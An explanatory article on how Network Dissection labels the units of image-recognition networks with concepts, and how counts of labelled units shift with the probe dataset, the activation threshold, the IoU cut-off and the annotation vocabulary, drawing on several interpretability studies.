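# How counts of concept-labelled units depend on the probe dataset and the scoring rules

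## What is counted when a unit is labelled with a concept?

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method for labelling the units of an image-recognition network with words. The user runs a trained network on photographs in which people have outlined and named the objects, parts and materials, then checks whether each unit's strong responses fall on one of the named things. A unit that responds mostly to lamps gets the label "lamp" if the match is good enough. The number of labelled units, or the number of different labels among them, then serves as a measure of how interpretable the network is.

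The units counted are parts of a convolutional neural network, which processes a photograph in a series of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters over the output of the layer below, and each filter produces a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern is present and low elsewhere. A unit (also called a "channel" or "neuron") is one filter together with its output, and the grid it produces for one image is its activation map. These maps are coarse. In AlexNet, a 2012 network used in much of the early work, the last convolutional layer has 256 units, and each turns a photograph of 227 × 227 pixels into a map of 13 × 13 values. Each value depends on one patch of the photograph, called its receptive field, and these patches are larger in later layers.

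Researchers became interested in single units because some respond to recognisable things they were not trained to recognise. One unit in a network trained to tell kinds of places apart responds to table lamps, although its training labels name only places, such as kitchens and coasts. Before 2017, researchers usually found such units by collecting the image patches that drive a unit hardest and asking people what the patches have in common. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the Network Dissection method, Zhou, Bau and colleagues argue that this kind of human judgement does not scale to networks as large as ResNet, a design with more than 100 layers. Their method replaces the human judge with a fixed calculation.

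In a post titled *network dissection* (2017), Bau took the interpretable units as a hint that "networks may be decomposing problems along human-understandable lines", and called the work a first step. On the project page for the method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues write that nobody yet fully understands whether interpretable units are evidence that a network has separated the factors of its problem.

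The 2017 paper also compares networks by their counts. Among four well-known designs from 2012 to 2016, ResNet had the highest count, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had higher counts than those trained on ImageNet, which has 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 mostly object classes. AlexNets trained on unlabelled data, for instance to colour grey photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. Batch normalisation, a standard training aid that rescales the values in each layer, lowered the count markedly. All these findings are comparisons of counts, so they depend on how the units are counted.

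### Broden, the labelled images

A probe dataset is a set of images that researchers run through a trained network to label its units. It is usually not the set the network was trained on. Zhou, Bau and colleagues built Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset) for *Network Dissection*, and their 2017 conference slides give its size as 63,305 images and 1,197 concepts. Those concepts form the vocabulary, the list of possible labels for a unit.

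Broden merges five existing collections. ADE supplies scenes with their objects and parts outlined, Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part supply further objects and parts, OpenSurfaces supplies materials, and the Describable Textures Dataset supplies images sorted by texture. The code that Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) released labels colours automatically. It gives each pixel the most probable of eleven colour names (black, blue, brown, grey, green, orange, pink, purple, red, white, yellow), using probabilities that earlier researchers had derived from images on Google.

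| Category | Classes | Source | Average images per class | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | ADE | 38 | whole image |
| Object | 584 | ADE, Pascal-Context | 491 | outlined pixels |
| Part | 234 | ADE, Pascal-Part | 854 | outlined pixels |
| Material | 32 | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | outlined pixels |
| Texture | 47 | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | whole image |
| Colour | 11 | computed from the image | 59,250 | single pixels |

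The number of images per concept varies widely between categories. The 468 kinds of scene average 38 images each, while the 11 colours average 59,250, so the average colour appears in about 94% of all the images. Broden includes only labels with at least 10 images.

The class counts in the table add up to 1,376, more than the 1,197 concepts that the group reports, probably because the same word can occur in more than one category. The released code assigns each such word to the category in which it has the greatest coverage.

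Bau and colleagues wanted every class to correspond to one English word, so when they combined the five collections, they merged labels that shared a synonym and ignored position words such as "left" and "top". They also blacklisted 29 synonyms that were too general to merge on, such as "machine" for "car". One pixel can carry several labels. For example, a black pixel that Pascal-Part describes as "left front cat leg" is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden.

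### From activations to a label

The calculation treats each unit as if it were a program for outlining one kind of thing, and measures how well it outlines each concept in turn. This takes one run over the images and no further training of the network.

That run produces the activation map $A_k(x)$ of every unit $k$ for every image $x$ in Broden. The values vary continuously, whereas an outline is a matter of yes or no, so the next step is to choose the value above which a unit counts as active. Network Dissection chooses this activation threshold, $T_k$, separately for each unit, such that the unit exceeds it at 0.5% of all map positions:

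$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005$$

Here $a_k$ is the unit's value at any position in any image. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 169 positions per image, so each unit has about 10.7 million values across the 63,305 images, of which the highest 53,000 or so count as active. Each unit has its own threshold, so the scale of its values makes no difference. The 0.5% applies to the whole dataset, so a unit can be active over much of one image and nowhere in the next hundred. Zhou and colleagues chose this strict level to bring out the narrow concepts a unit responds to.

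A map of 13 × 13 values is coarser than an annotation drawn at the resolution of a photograph, so the method enlarges the map to the annotation's size by bilinear interpolation. This places each value at the centre of its receptive field and fills in the points between values with weighted averages of their neighbours. The unit's mask, $M_k(x)$, consists of the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. A unit may respond to something off-centre in its receptive field, and Zhou and colleagues mention that the mask may then be a few pixels out of place. The interpolation routine can also affect the results. *NetDissect Lite*, the faster version of the code from the group's CSAILVision account, uses a different routine, and according to its documentation the results may differ slightly.

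What remains is to compare the unit's mask with the annotators' mask $L_c(x)$, the pixels that carry the concept $c$. The measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two masks share divided by the area that either of them covers:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The bars stand for the number of pixels. A score of 1 means that the unit is active on exactly the pixels that annotators marked as $c$, and a score of 0 means that it is active on none of them. The pixel counts are summed over all photographs before the division, so the result is one score for the whole dataset, not an average over photographs. A photograph in which a lamp fills half the frame therefore counts for more than one with a small lamp in the corner. A photograph that contains a lamp on which the unit is inactive adds to the denominator but not to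 the numerator.

Suppose a unit is active on 100,000 pixels, lamps cover 150,000, and 10,000 pixels belong to both. The union is then 240,000 pixels, and the IoU is about 0.042.

Bau and colleagues sum for each concept only over the Broden images that have at least one label from the same category. Nobody marked textures in the ADE photographs or scenes in the texture images, and a unit's response to a chequered floor in an ADE kitchen should not lower its score for "chequered" just because the floor's texture was not labelled. The sums for "chequered" therefore cover only the texture images, at most about 6,600 of them (47 classes with 140 images each on average). The sums for "kitchen" cover the images with a scene label, roughly 17,800 by the same arithmetic. The sums for "green" cover practically all of Broden, since the code computes colours for every image.

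Under this rule, the released code counts a unit's active pixels for each category only in the images that qualify, adds the concept's pixels, subtracts the overlap, and divides the overlap by the result. The threshold $T_k$ comes from all 63,305 images but the score comes from only some of them, so a unit that is active at 0.5% of positions overall may be active at more than 4% of positions in the texture images, which make up about a tenth of Broden, and at hardly any in the rest. The rule selects whole images, so if a photograph has even one labelled object, the unit's activity anywhere in it counts, including in areas with no object label. According to a comment in the code, the group considered leaving out these unlabelled pixels, found that this "does not work that well", and dropped the idea.

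Each unit now has a score for every concept. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector for a concept if its IoU exceeds 0.04, so the lamp unit in the example above would just pass. They report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but leave the ranking of the networks stable. A unit that passes for several concepts keeps only the one with the highest score.

So the label is the best-scoring word on a list, which can differ from what a person would say. In an AlexNet trained on Places, annotators described one unit in the fourth convolutional layer as a window detector, while Network Dissection labelled it "chequered". Network Dissection labelled another unit "crosswalk", where a person had written "horizontal lines". In each case, both descriptions reasonably fit similar image patches.

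### Counting units and counting concepts

Once the units of a layer have their labels, one can count the number of units that qualify as detectors or the number of different concepts among their labels, which Bau and colleagues call the number of unique detectors. The second number is lower whenever several units share a label. In the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on Places, units 144 and 200 are both labelled "mountain", with IoU scores of 0.13 and 0.11, so they add two to the number of detectors but only one to the number of unique detectors. In that layer, 81 of the 256 units detect an object, but together they detect only 40 different objects.

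*Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short 2017 paper by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives both figures for four networks. The figures cover only object concepts in the last convolutional layer. The last column of the table comes from division.

| Network | Trained on | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected | Units per object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 49 | 21 | 2.3 |
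| AlexNet | Places | 81 | 40 | 2.0 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 858 | 75 | 11.4 |
| ResNet | Places | 774 | 84 | 9.2 |

For AlexNet, training on Places produced more detectors and more unique detectors than training on ImageNet. For ResNet, training on ImageNet produced more detectors, but training on Places produced more unique detectors. This may be partly because many units in the networks trained on ImageNet share a label. Dog detectors were the most common kind in those networks, and a hundred units labelled "dog" count as a hundred detectors but only one unique detector.

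The counts also depend on the size of the layer. The last convolutional layer of this ResNet has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's. It has roughly ten to eighteen times as many object detectors as AlexNet's, but only two to four times as many different objects. The number of unique detectors cannot exceed the number of detectors, since each unit keeps one label, or the number of concepts in the vocabulary. The number of detectors is limited only by the number of units. Bau and colleagues tested the effect of width by tripling the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. Both counts rose, with almost no change in classification accuracy. Widening the layer further to 1,024 and 2,048 units brought no significant increase in unique concepts. They could not say whether the limit lay in AlexNet's ability to separate concepts or in the number of separate concepts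 that help with recognising scenes.

Zhou and colleagues measure a network's interpretability by its number of unique detectors because they judged that this number better reflects the diversity and coverage of the concepts. They acknowledge that it might favour large networks. Dividing it by the number of units in the layer corrects for size and changes the ranking, so that VGG is highest instead of ResNet.

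In their paper, Bau and colleagues count each unit once, under its best label, but a sample plotting script in their released code counts units separately for each category. A unit whose best object and best texture both score above 0.04 therefore adds one to the object detectors and one to the texture detectors.

### The choices behind the count

Bau and colleagues state the main condition, that "network dissection works only as well as the underlying data set". A unit that responds to something people would readily recognise will score badly if Broden has no label for it. The choice of images and words is one of several that researchers make outside the network, and changing any of them can change the count.

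- The probe dataset supplies the images, and with them the activation threshold and the occasions on which a unit can overlap with a concept.
- The vocabulary and the detail of the annotation determine which words a unit can receive, for instance whether "leg" is available or only "cat".
- The activation threshold, 0.5% of positions in the 2017 method, sets how large an area counts as the unit's response.
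- The IoU cut-off, 0.04 in the 2017 method, sets how good a match must be before the unit counts as a detector.
- The matching score, for which IoU is only one candidate, determines which concept comes out on top when several overlap with the same unit.
- A test of learnability, meaning how well a simple classifier trained on a network's features can recognise a concept, can exclude concepts before any matching takes place.
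- The number of images per concept, for which Broden's minimum is ten, affects how easily a label would change if someone drew a different set of images.
- The labels themselves can come from human annotators, as most of Broden's do, or from another model.
- The baseline gives the count something to compare with, such as the same layer after a random rotation has mixed its units, which left 80% fewer unique detectors in an AlexNet trained on Places.
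- The published figure can be the number of detectors, the number of unique detectors, or either of these as a share of the layer.

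## How much do the labels change with the probe dataset?

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022; presented at CVPR 2023), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues ran a network on one of Broden's source collections at a time to see whether its units kept their labels. This was part of a study of methods that explain image classifiers in terms of named concepts.

### One network, two collections of photographs

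Their network was an 18-layer ResNet (ResNet18) trained on Places365 to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They labelled its units once with Broden's ADE20k images (19,733 photographs) and once with its Pascal images (10,103 photographs). Both runs used the same network, code (NetDissect Lite) and IoU cut-off (0.04).

The layer just before the classifier has 512 units, and 123 of them passed the cut-off on both collections. Many of these had a different label on each collection. Unit 257 is labelled a tent detector on ADE20k (IoU 0.042) and a bus detector on Pascal (0.279). Unit 239 changes from pool table (0.069) to horse (0.171), and unit 384 from washer (0.043) to bicycle (0.201).

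Ramaswamy and colleagues report in their main text that 60 of the 123 units (49%) received very different labels, but in their appendix they give the number as 69 (56%) and call it a majority. The conference version, *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), has the same discrepancy between its main text and its supplement, and neither version explains it. Readers can check only the larger number, because the supplement prints both labels and both scores for all 123 units, then lists the disagreeing units again with further scores, and that second list has 69 rows.

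Whether two labels are "very different" is also a matter of judgement. Only 24 of the 123 units received the same word from both collections. Another 30 received words that the group judged similar enough. Some of these are synonyms, such as "plane" and "airplane", but others are looser pairs, such as "runway" and "airplane" or "person" and "hair". The group counted changes from "car" to "bus" and from "sea" to "boat" as very different. Someone who insisted on identical words would count 99 changed labels, and someone who accepted things that usually appear together would count fewer than 69. Either way, a large share of the labels depended on the choice of photographs.

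### Could one unit detect both things?

A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated concepts. If unit 257 responded to both tents and buses, its label from each collection might be the concept that collection shows more clearly, and both labels would be right. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues scored each of the 69 units for both of its labels on both collections, giving four scores per unit. The table shows six of the units.

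| Unit | Label from ADE20k | Its IoU on ADE20k | Its IoU on Pascal | Label from Pascal | Its IoU on Pascal | Its IoU on ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | 0.005 | bus | 0.279 | 0.0 |
| 185 | chair | 0.077 | 0.011 | horse | 0.153 | 0.014 |
| 126 | stove | 0.064 | 0.005 | bottle | 0.163 | 0.029 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | 0.006 | TV monitor | 0.086 | 0.0 |
| 172 | car | 0.055 | 0.015 | bus | 0.101 | 0.0 |
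| 383 | bed | 0.069 | 0.010 | curtain | 0.079 | 0.064 |

A polysemantic unit would be expected to pass the cut-off for both labels on at least one of the collections, but only 7 of the 69 units did. Unit 383, for example, passes for both "bed" and "curtain" on ADE20k. For the other 62, each label passed only on the collection it came from, and Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units do not explain the disagreement.

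This check is limited because the two collections use different words for some of the same objects. In the published list, ADE20k has "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" where Pascal has "bus", "airplane" and "train". In 18 of the 69 disagreements the Pascal label is one of those three words, and in all 18 its score on ADE20k is exactly 0.0. This probably means that no pixel in ADE20k carries the word, so the score doesn't measure how the unit responds to the object. Unit 172, for example, overlaps best with buses on Pascal and with cars on ADE20k. The relevant comparison is its score for "autobus" on ADE20k, which could be anything up to 0.055, the score of the winning label "car". The unit may well respond to road vehicles in general.

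A unit can also score low on a concept it responds to strongly if that concept is rare in the collection. So the check makes it unlikely that most of the 69 units strongly detect both concepts, but some may still respond to both.

### Three ways a dataset acts on a label

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), a study of the measures researchers use to score unit labels, treats the score as a function of the network, the probe dataset and the description. Network Dissection uses the probe dataset at three points in the calculation.

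**The activation threshold depends on the images.** The active share is always 0.5% of map positions, which equals the area of about 99 complete photographs in ADE20k and about 51 in Pascal. Suppose a unit responds most strongly to buses and less strongly to tents. If buses fill 1% of the area of one collection, they can take up the whole 0.5%, and the threshold will be high. If they fill only 0.05% of the other collection, they can account for at most a tenth of the active area. The threshold then has to fall until weaker responses, perhaps to tents, make up the rest, so the same unit's mask covers mostly something other than buses.

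**The base rates set the union.** The base rate of a concept is the share of images or pixels that carry it, and it limits the IoU that even an ideal detector can reach. If a unit is active on $a$ pixels and the concept covers $c$ pixels, the overlap cannot be larger than the smaller of the two, and the union cannot be smaller than the larger:

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{\min(a,c)}{\max(a,c)}$$

Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. If we assume for simplicity that a dog fills a tenth of each image in which it appears, dogs cover 1.2% of the area of Pascal and 0.05% of the area of ADE20k. The unit is active on 0.5% of the area of each dataset, so its best possible IoU for "dog" is 0.42 on Pascal and 0.10 on ADE20k. A less than ideal dog unit could easily pass on Pascal but fail on ADE20k, or match a more common concept better there. By the same bound, a concept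 that covers less than 0.02% of the area can never reach an IoU of 0.04.

**The dataset's vocabulary limits which labels a unit can get.** *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating unit labels, names the fixed word list as a constraint of Network Dissection, and each dataset has its own list. In the comparison above, "vineyard", "hovel" and "cradle" occur only among the labels from ADE20k, and "muzzle" and "wineglass" only among those from Pascal. Some of these differences come from the annotators' choice of words and others from what the photographs contain.

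The threshold, the base rates and the vocabulary all change when ADE20k is swapped for Pascal, so we can't tell how much each contributes to the headline figure of 60 or 69. Vocabulary is not the whole explanation, because in many rows of the four-score list both words appear in both collections. On Pascal, unit 185 scores 0.153 for "horse" and 0.011 for "chair", while on ADE20k it scores 0.014 for "horse" and 0.077 for "chair". Even units that kept their label could have very different scores. Unit 37 is labelled a boat detector on both datasets, but its IoU is 0.213 on Pascal and 0.043 on ADE20k, barely above the threshold.

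The word is the same in these cases, so the difference must come from the photographs or from how people outlined the concepts in them. One could separate the effect of the threshold from that of the base rates by applying each unit's threshold from one collection to the other, or by removing photographs until a concept is equally common in both.

The photographs also differ in ways that base rates do not capture. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at random examples and found that Pascal's bedroom pictures tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, with little of the room around it, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms. They also found that tree farm pictures include people in Pascal but not in ADE20k. They suspect that such differences, together with the base rates, changed the explanations.

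### A stricter cut-off, and the effect on the count

Many of the changed labels, such as "tent" for unit 257, had scores only just above 0.04, so a stricter cut-off might remove the disagreement. This can be checked with the published list. The table includes only units that exceed a given cut-off on both collections, and uses the group's own judgement of which labels are very different.

| IoU cut-off on both collections | Units that pass on both | Very different labels | Share |
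|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 123 | 69 | 56% |
| 0.06 | 45 | 21 | 47% |
| 0.08 | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| 0.10 | 3 | 0 | 0% |

Only three units remain at a cut-off of 0.1, and their labels agree. They detect cars (unit 454), water (484) and sofas (500). At 0.08, the labels disagree for units 104 (cradle or bus), 446 (pool table or TV monitor) and 477 (desk or TV monitor). Desks and TV monitors often stand together.

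The bound on IoU explains part of this pattern. To score above 0.1 on both collections, a unit needs a concept that is neither too rare nor too widespread in either, and such a concept is more likely to be the unit's best match on both. Raising the cut-off therefore removes weak matches and selects the concepts on which the two collections are most alike.

In practice, researchers usually have only one probe dataset and can apply a strict cut-off only to that one, which protects much less against labels that change with the dataset. Of the 123 units, 31 score at least 0.1 on Pascal, and 13 of these have a very different label on ADE20k. Of the 17 that score at least 0.1 on ADE20k, 6 have a very different label on Pascal. The highest score in the list is 0.279, for a unit labelled "bus" on Pascal and "tent" on ADE20k.

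These figures describe changes in labels, but they don't show how much the number of detectors changed. The comparison covers only the 123 units that passed on both ADE20k and Pascal, so the number of detectors is the same for both datasets. Comparing the layer's totals would also require the units that passed on only one dataset.

The 123 units in the list have 57 different labels with ADE20k and 45 with Pascal. With Pascal, 11 units are labelled "bus", 10 "airplane" and 10 "TV monitor", whereas the most common label with ADE20k is "pool table", with 7 units. So changing the photographs and words could reduce the number of unique detectors by about a fifth, even if the number of detectors stayed the same. This count covers only part of one layer, and the difference for the full layer might be larger or smaller.

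### Concept vectors and class explanations

The same study includes two other ways of explaining a network with concepts, and both gave different results on the two collections.

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) looks for a concept in a whole layer instead of a single unit. It trains a linear classifier on the layer's features to distinguish images that contain the concept from images that do not. The classifier's weights, one per unit, form the concept activation vector. For each of 32 concepts with a base rate above 1%, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector on each of the two collections and measured the cosine similarity between them. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are perpendicular.

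The classifiers worked well. Their average AUC was 92.0% on ADE20k and 88.1% on Pascal, where AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. Yet the two vectors for the same concept were not very similar. The 32 published cosines have a mean of 0.087, which matches the average in the accompanying table, and a median of 0.078, which is probably what the main text reports as the average. The most similar pair was "ceiling", at 0.267, and the pair for "sofa" had a cosine of −0.009, although both sofa classifiers had an AUC above 91%. For comparison, two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero.

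The two classifiers may still recognise the same thing. A layer's features overlap a good deal, so many different sets of weights can separate the same images about equally well, and training on different photographs may produce any of them. But one cannot treat a single vector as *the* network's direction for "sofa". *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a later study using artificial images, reports that these vectors can also depend on where in the image the concept appears. The vector for stripes on the left differs from the vector for stripes on the right.

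The other method in the study explains a whole class, for instance why the network calls a photograph a corn field. It fits a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts annotators marked in each image, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts in the model small. With ADE20k, the most important concepts for "corn field" were field, plant, sky and streetlight. With Pascal, they were tire, sky, dog, water and signboard. For "indoor ice hockey arena", they changed from grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k to plaything and road with Pascal.

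Piratla, Heo and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty-Aware*, repeated the swap for class explanations, again with a ResNet18 trained on Places365. They chose 50 scene classes with at least 20 images in each of ADE20k and Pascal, and ranked about 730 concepts by importance for each class. They divided each rank by the number of concepts to get a score between 0 and 1, then measured how much the scores differed between the two datasets, averaged over the important concepts.

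The average gap was 0.41 for both TCAV and the linear model fitted to human annotations. If the second ranking were random, a concept at the top of the first would move by about 0.5 on average, so 0.41 is a large shift. Two methods that replace the annotations with outputs from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, had gaps of 0.32 and 0.33.

Piratla and colleagues proposed a method that also estimates the uncertainty of each concept's importance, and it reduced the gap to 0.19. The method gives almost no importance to concepts that are rare in or missing from the probe dataset. This fits the base-rate explanation, since much of the change seems to come from concepts that rarely appear in one of the collections. It also means that some of the better agreement comes from setting aside concepts on which the two collections conflict. These results are about classes, and the method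 does not carry over directly to Network Dissection, which has no such estimate of uncertainty.

### Matching the probe images to the training images

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset whose images resemble those on which the network was trained. They also propose a way to measure the resemblance:

1. Run the trained network on the probe images and record its predictions.
2. Erase the network's last layer, the one that turns features into class scores, and keep all the other layers as they are.
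3. Train a new last layer on the probe images to reproduce the recorded predictions.
4. Measure how often the new predictions agree with the old ones.

If the probe images represented the training images perfectly, the new layer should learn to behave much like the old one. For the Places365 network, the new layer's predictions matched the old ones 63.7% of the time on Pascal and 75.7% on ADE20k. For comparison, the group ran the same test on a bird classifier using photographs from CUB, the 200-species dataset it was trained on, and found 89.3% agreement.

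They treat these percentages as upper limits on how much of a network's behaviour a probe dataset can explain, because any explanation in terms of labelled concepts has less information than the new layer, which can use all the features. By this measure, ADE20k suits the Places365 network better than Pascal, though it is still far from a full match.

The percentages also depend on the number of images. Pascal has half as many photographs as ADE20k, about 28 per scene class on average against 54, and a new layer trained on fewer examples would do worse even if the photographs were equally suitable. The test also measures the network's class predictions, so it does not directly estimate how many unit labels are wrong.

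When the probe dataset is a very poor match for the training data, units can get labels that have nothing to do with the network's task. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, took a ResNet50 trained to recognise the bird species in CUB and labelled the 2,048 units of its last convolutional layer with ADE20k, which shows mostly rooms, streets and landscapes. The labels for the strongest activations included "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, and "car", with 0.22.

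Their method differs from Network Dissection in two ways that affect the scores. It divides each unit's activations into five ranges, and it allows combinations of up to three concepts, such as "cat and white", which can overlap with a unit better than a single word. With this method, the average IoU in the highest range was 0.052, above the usual cut-off of 0.04, even though the photographs came from the wrong domain. So a unit can pass, sometimes with a high score, on images that give little evidence of its role in the network. One hundred people rated how relevant the explanations were to the task from 1 to 5, and the explanations based on ADE20k averaged 1.51. La Rosa and Gilpin advise against borrowing an annotated dataset in this way.

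Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found the same problem in the 2018 language model BERT. For *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), they collected the sentences that most strongly activate single units. With questions from Quora, unit 221 in the last layer seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. With passages from Wikipedia, it seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date, and with sentences from novels, to something else. Across four collections of text, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests that a more varied collection of text reduces the problem but does not remove it.

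Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. Matching the probe images to the training images shows what a unit does on the kind of input the network was built for, while testing on several different datasets shows whether the label holds beyond that input. A label that changes between datasets may still be correct within each one. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that, in their own case, explanations apply only to images from the same distribution as the probe dataset.

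*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that Network Dissection's labels were more stable than a newer method's when new samples were drawn from a single dataset. But every sample contains the same kinds of photographs and the same words, so this doesn't test how the labels change when either of those changes.

The evidence on unit labels is also limited, as Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge, because they tested Network Dissection on one network with one pair of probe datasets. They concede that their advice to match the probe dataset to the training data is "easier said than done", and they call for new probe datasets that are more diverse and of higher quality. Very few large image datasets have concept labels, so researchers tend to use Broden or CUB regardless of what their network was trained on.

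## What if the dataset lacks the right concept or the right level of detail?

Even if a dataset's photographs suit a network, its labels may not include the concept a unit responds to. The unit then either fails the cut-off or gets the name of a concept that happens to overlap with what it responds to. The dataset may also have a related label that is too broad or too narrow, so that a unit that responds to any four-legged animal counts as a dog detector.

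### How often people accepted the labels

In 2017, Bau and colleagues checked their labels against descriptions written by people, for all five convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained on Places. Zhou and colleagues give the procedure in more detail:

1. Three people looked at the image patches that drove a unit hardest, and each wrote a short phrase with a confidence score. The group kept the most common phrase, or the most confident one if all three differed.
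2. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, judged whether the phrase was valid. Units whose phrase they accepted counted as interpretable.
3. Raters then saw fifteen images with the unit's active patches highlighted, together with one phrase, and voted on whether it described most of the patches. The phrase came either from a person or from Network Dissection, and the raters did not know which.

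| Layer | Interpretable units | Human phrase accepted | Network Dissection label accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages cover only the interpretable units. This favours the human phrases, because a unit entered the comparison only if raters had already accepted its human phrase once.

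The gap is widest in the first layer, where raters accepted Network Dissection's label for only 21 of the 57 units. Bau and colleagues attribute this to Broden's vocabulary, whose colour and texture words match good descriptions for only a minority of these units. Zhou and colleagues also split the results by type of description. In the first layer, 36 of the interpretable units respond to colours and 19 to textures. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 44% of the colour units and 26% of the texture units, while they accepted the human phrases for 92% and 68%.

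A shortage of words easily explains the texture result, since Broden has only 47 texture classes. The colour result is more surprising, because Broden has a colour name for every pixel. But a first-layer unit takes input from only a tiny patch of the image, and it may respond to something that none of the eleven colour names describes well, such as the border between a blue area and an orange one. This is a guess, because the test doesn't separate missing words from other causes of a bad label, such as the activation threshold or the matching score.

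The problem with textures persists in the last layer. Raters accepted Network Dissection's label for 39% of the 23 texture units there, against 96% for the human phrases. The layer's overall acceptance rate for Network Dissection's labels is higher, at 71%, mainly because 114 of its 194 interpretable units respond to objects, and raters accepted 75% of those labels. For the 21 scene units, raters accepted Network Dissection's labels slightly more often than the human phrases (86% against 81%, a difference of one unit).

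So Broden's labels fit late layers better than early ones, which may explain part of any rise in the count from early to late layers. It probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because people also found more units interpretable in the last layer (76%) than in the first (59%).

### Words that are too narrow or too broad

The label "crosswalk" may be too narrow for the unit that a person described as "horizontal lines". Crosswalk stripes often appear as horizontal lines in photographs, so the unit does overlap with crosswalks, but it might also respond to a window blind or a flight of steps. The label also adds "crosswalk" to the layer's unique detectors, even though the unit may not be specific to crosswalks.

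Other units respond to more than any one word covers. Bau and colleagues describe a GoogLeNet unit that responds to both horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets. The label for such a unit describes only part of what it responds to, which lowers its score.

To see by how much, suppose a unit is active on exactly the pixels that show animals. Suppose also that the dataset has $n$ kinds of animal, each covering the same area, and no label for animals in general. The unit's IoU with "animal" would be 1, but its IoU with "horse", or with any other single kind, is only

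$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{1}{n}$$

A very fine vocabulary can undercount units that respond to general things. If a dataset labels only individual kinds of animal, and each kind covers the same area, a perfect animal detector scores 0.25 when there are four kinds and easily passes the 0.04 threshold. With 25 or more kinds, its score no longer exceeds 0.04, so it would not count as a detector.

One remedy is to arrange the words in a hierarchy. *HINT* (2022) arranges the 1,000 classes of ImageNet using WordNet, a dictionary database that links each word to more general ones, then looks for the units that contribute most to each concept at each level. In a VGG-19 network, unit 445 contributed the most to "animal", "vertebrate", "mammal" and "carnivore", and also contributed to "canine". Because a unit can fit several levels at once, the number of unique detectors depends on which level one uses.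 *HINT* measures contributions to recognising a concept, but measuring overlap with an outlined area would raise the same difficulty. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) handles this by labelling units with specific words, then grouping them under parent categories.

Human annotations can be merged into more general concepts, but splitting them into more specific ones requires looking at the photographs again. For example, outlines of cats and dogs can be combined into outlines of animals, as in an earlier method that La Rosa and Gilpin mention, but outlines of cats don't show which cats are Siamese. In La Rosa and Gilpin's own method, the user supplies several lists of concepts at different levels of generality, and the calculation selects the level that best fits each unit. A segmentation model draws the outlines, which introduces its own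 errors.

Another remedy is to combine the concepts the dataset does have. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) describes units with formulas that join concepts with "and", "or" and "not". One formula of length ten, with an IoU of 0.133, begins "vineyard or orchard or corn". All three involve crops planted in rows, so the formula may stand for one concept that the dataset doesn't label, which the reader has to infer from the terms.

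### Outlines, boxes and whole-image labels

The level of detail also depends on how annotators mark a concept. Broden mixes outlines with whole-image labels, and medical datasets often use boxes, which are quicker to draw than outlines.

Suppose a lamp covers 2,000 pixels of a 200 × 200 photograph, and a box around the lamp covers 4,000. A unit is active on 1,500 pixels, of which 1,000 are on the lamp, 400 are elsewhere in the box, and 100 are outside the box. The table shows the unit's IoU for "lamp" with each kind of annotation, assuming this photograph is the whole dataset.

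| Annotation | Pixels labelled "lamp" | Overlap | Union | IoU | Exceeds 0.04? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 0.40 | yes |
| Box | 4,000 | 1,400 | 4,100 | 0.34 | yes |
| Whole image | 40,000 | 1,500 | 40,000 | 0.0375 | no |

The unit does the same thing in all three rows. When a label covers the whole image, a unit that is active only in the labelled images has an IoU equal to the fraction of their total area where it is active. Such a unit therefore counts as a "kitchen" detector only if it is active on more than 4% of the total area of the kitchen photographs. A unit that responds to stoves might fail this test, though stoves are good evidence of a kitchen.

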